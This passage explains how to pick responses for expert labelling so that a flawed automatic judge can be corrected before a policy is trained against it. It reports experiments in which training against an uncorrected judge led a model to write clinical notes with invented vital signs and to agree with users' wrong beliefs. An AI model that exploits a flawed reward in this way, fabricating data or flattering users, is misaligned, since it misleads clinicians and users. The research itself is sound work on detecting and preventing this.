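If the baseline is the reference policy, the supervised term equals, up to a constant, the forward KL penalty that Fisch and colleagues added to DPO. In their tests, adding the penalty gave no advantage over distillation. The term does penalise moving nearly all the probability to responses outside the data, which can happen under DPO without the term. It can't help when the preference data consistently favour a bad response, because every reward that fits those data well will share the mistake, and correcting it takes new information.

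### Choosing which responses experts should check

New labels help most where an error would affect the trained policy. In their multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of mistakes. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the one wrong answer that the checker accepted everywhere, compared with 90.9% when they removed the scattered mistakes. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

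*How to post-train on a surrogate* asks where to look for the mistakes that matter. In its procedure, experts label a small number of responses, a developer uses the labels to correct an automatic judge, and the policy then trains against the corrected judge. The paper measures the result by the penalised objective J under the true reward. If the labelled responses come from a distribution ρ, the shortfall from the best possible J is at most

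(1/(2β)) · C · Var_ρ(r_true − r)

The variance measures the errors that remain in the corrected score r on responses from ρ. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a target to its probability under ρ, across all responses and the targets for r, r_true and every mixture of the two. If ρ is the reference policy, C can be very large, because a bad response can be rare under ρ and common under a target.

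The true reward is unknown, so the paper considers a set of plausible rewards close to the original judge. For each response, it takes the highest probability that any of these rewards' targets would give it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The resulting "envelope" distribution has the smallest worst-case C of all ways of choosing responses to label.

For one choice of set, the envelope depends only on p, the response's probability under the policy that training against the uncorrected judge would produce. Before rescaling, it is

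p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−s/β)), where s = min(M/√(p(1 − p)), S)

M limits the standard deviation of the judge's plausible errors under that policy, and S limits the difference between the largest and smallest error. Suppose two answers have p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, s = 1 for both, and β = 0.25. The envelope then gives the rarer answer a probability of 0.26, so experts check both kinds of answer.

To sample from the envelope, a developer can train a policy against the original judge, generate responses with that policy, and keep rarer responses with higher probability. Alternatively, the developer can train a policy with a bonus for rare responses.

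### Tests of envelope sampling

In the first test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored them for completeness. The judge's criteria rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra took the place of a physician and rated how acceptable each note was, from 0 to 1.

For each correction, GPT-5.6 Sol saw eight rated notes and rewrote the judge's criteria. The notes came either from the original model or from the envelope. The researchers then trained the model against each corrected judge with DPO, for up to 128 updates and with three random seeds:

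| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, judge corrected on original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, judge corrected on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The difference in acceptability between the two trained models was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Eight well-chosen notes were enough to prevent most of the harm, but training still raised acceptability by only 0.007 over the untrained model. The original judge's completeness score rose under both corrections, so it didn't reveal the difference in acceptability.

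The second test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. Each question allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's, which made it possible to compute the target exactly instead of training a model. A judge instructed to reward agreement scored the answers. At β = 0.25, the target for its scores raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

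They then replaced the judge's score with the true one for every labelled answer. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and the judge's mistakes were on the incorrect ones. The error rate was 2.1% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

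That ratio of about 31 matches the theory. If K different bad responses have a total probability of ε under the reference, finding them all takes on the order of K · log K labels when sampling from the envelope and (K/ε) · log K when sampling from the reference. With ε near 0.03, the second number is about 32 times the first. The calculation assumes that each label corrects only its own response. Rewriting a judge's criteria can correct many similar responses at once, which is presumably why eight notes were enough in the clinical test.

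Both tests show that it helps to look beyond the original model's typical responses, but they don't show that the envelope is necessary. In the clinical test, the researchers set S to keep about 80% of the notes generated by the policy trained against the original judge, so no note can be more than 1.25 times as likely under the envelope as under that policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* also reports that labelling the policy's own responses was sufficient in both tests. Developers who repeat RLHF in rounds already do something similar when they collect new comparisons on the latest model's responses.

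The envelope has a clearer advantage when the judge makes several mistakes of different sizes, or when it underrates good responses. Training against a judge that underrates the best responses moves the policy away from them, so experts who check only that policy's output will rarely see the mistake. The envelope keeps some probability on those responses if the true reward lies within the assumed distance of the judge. Developers usually can't verify this, and if the judge is wrong by more than M and S allow, the labels could still miss its errors.
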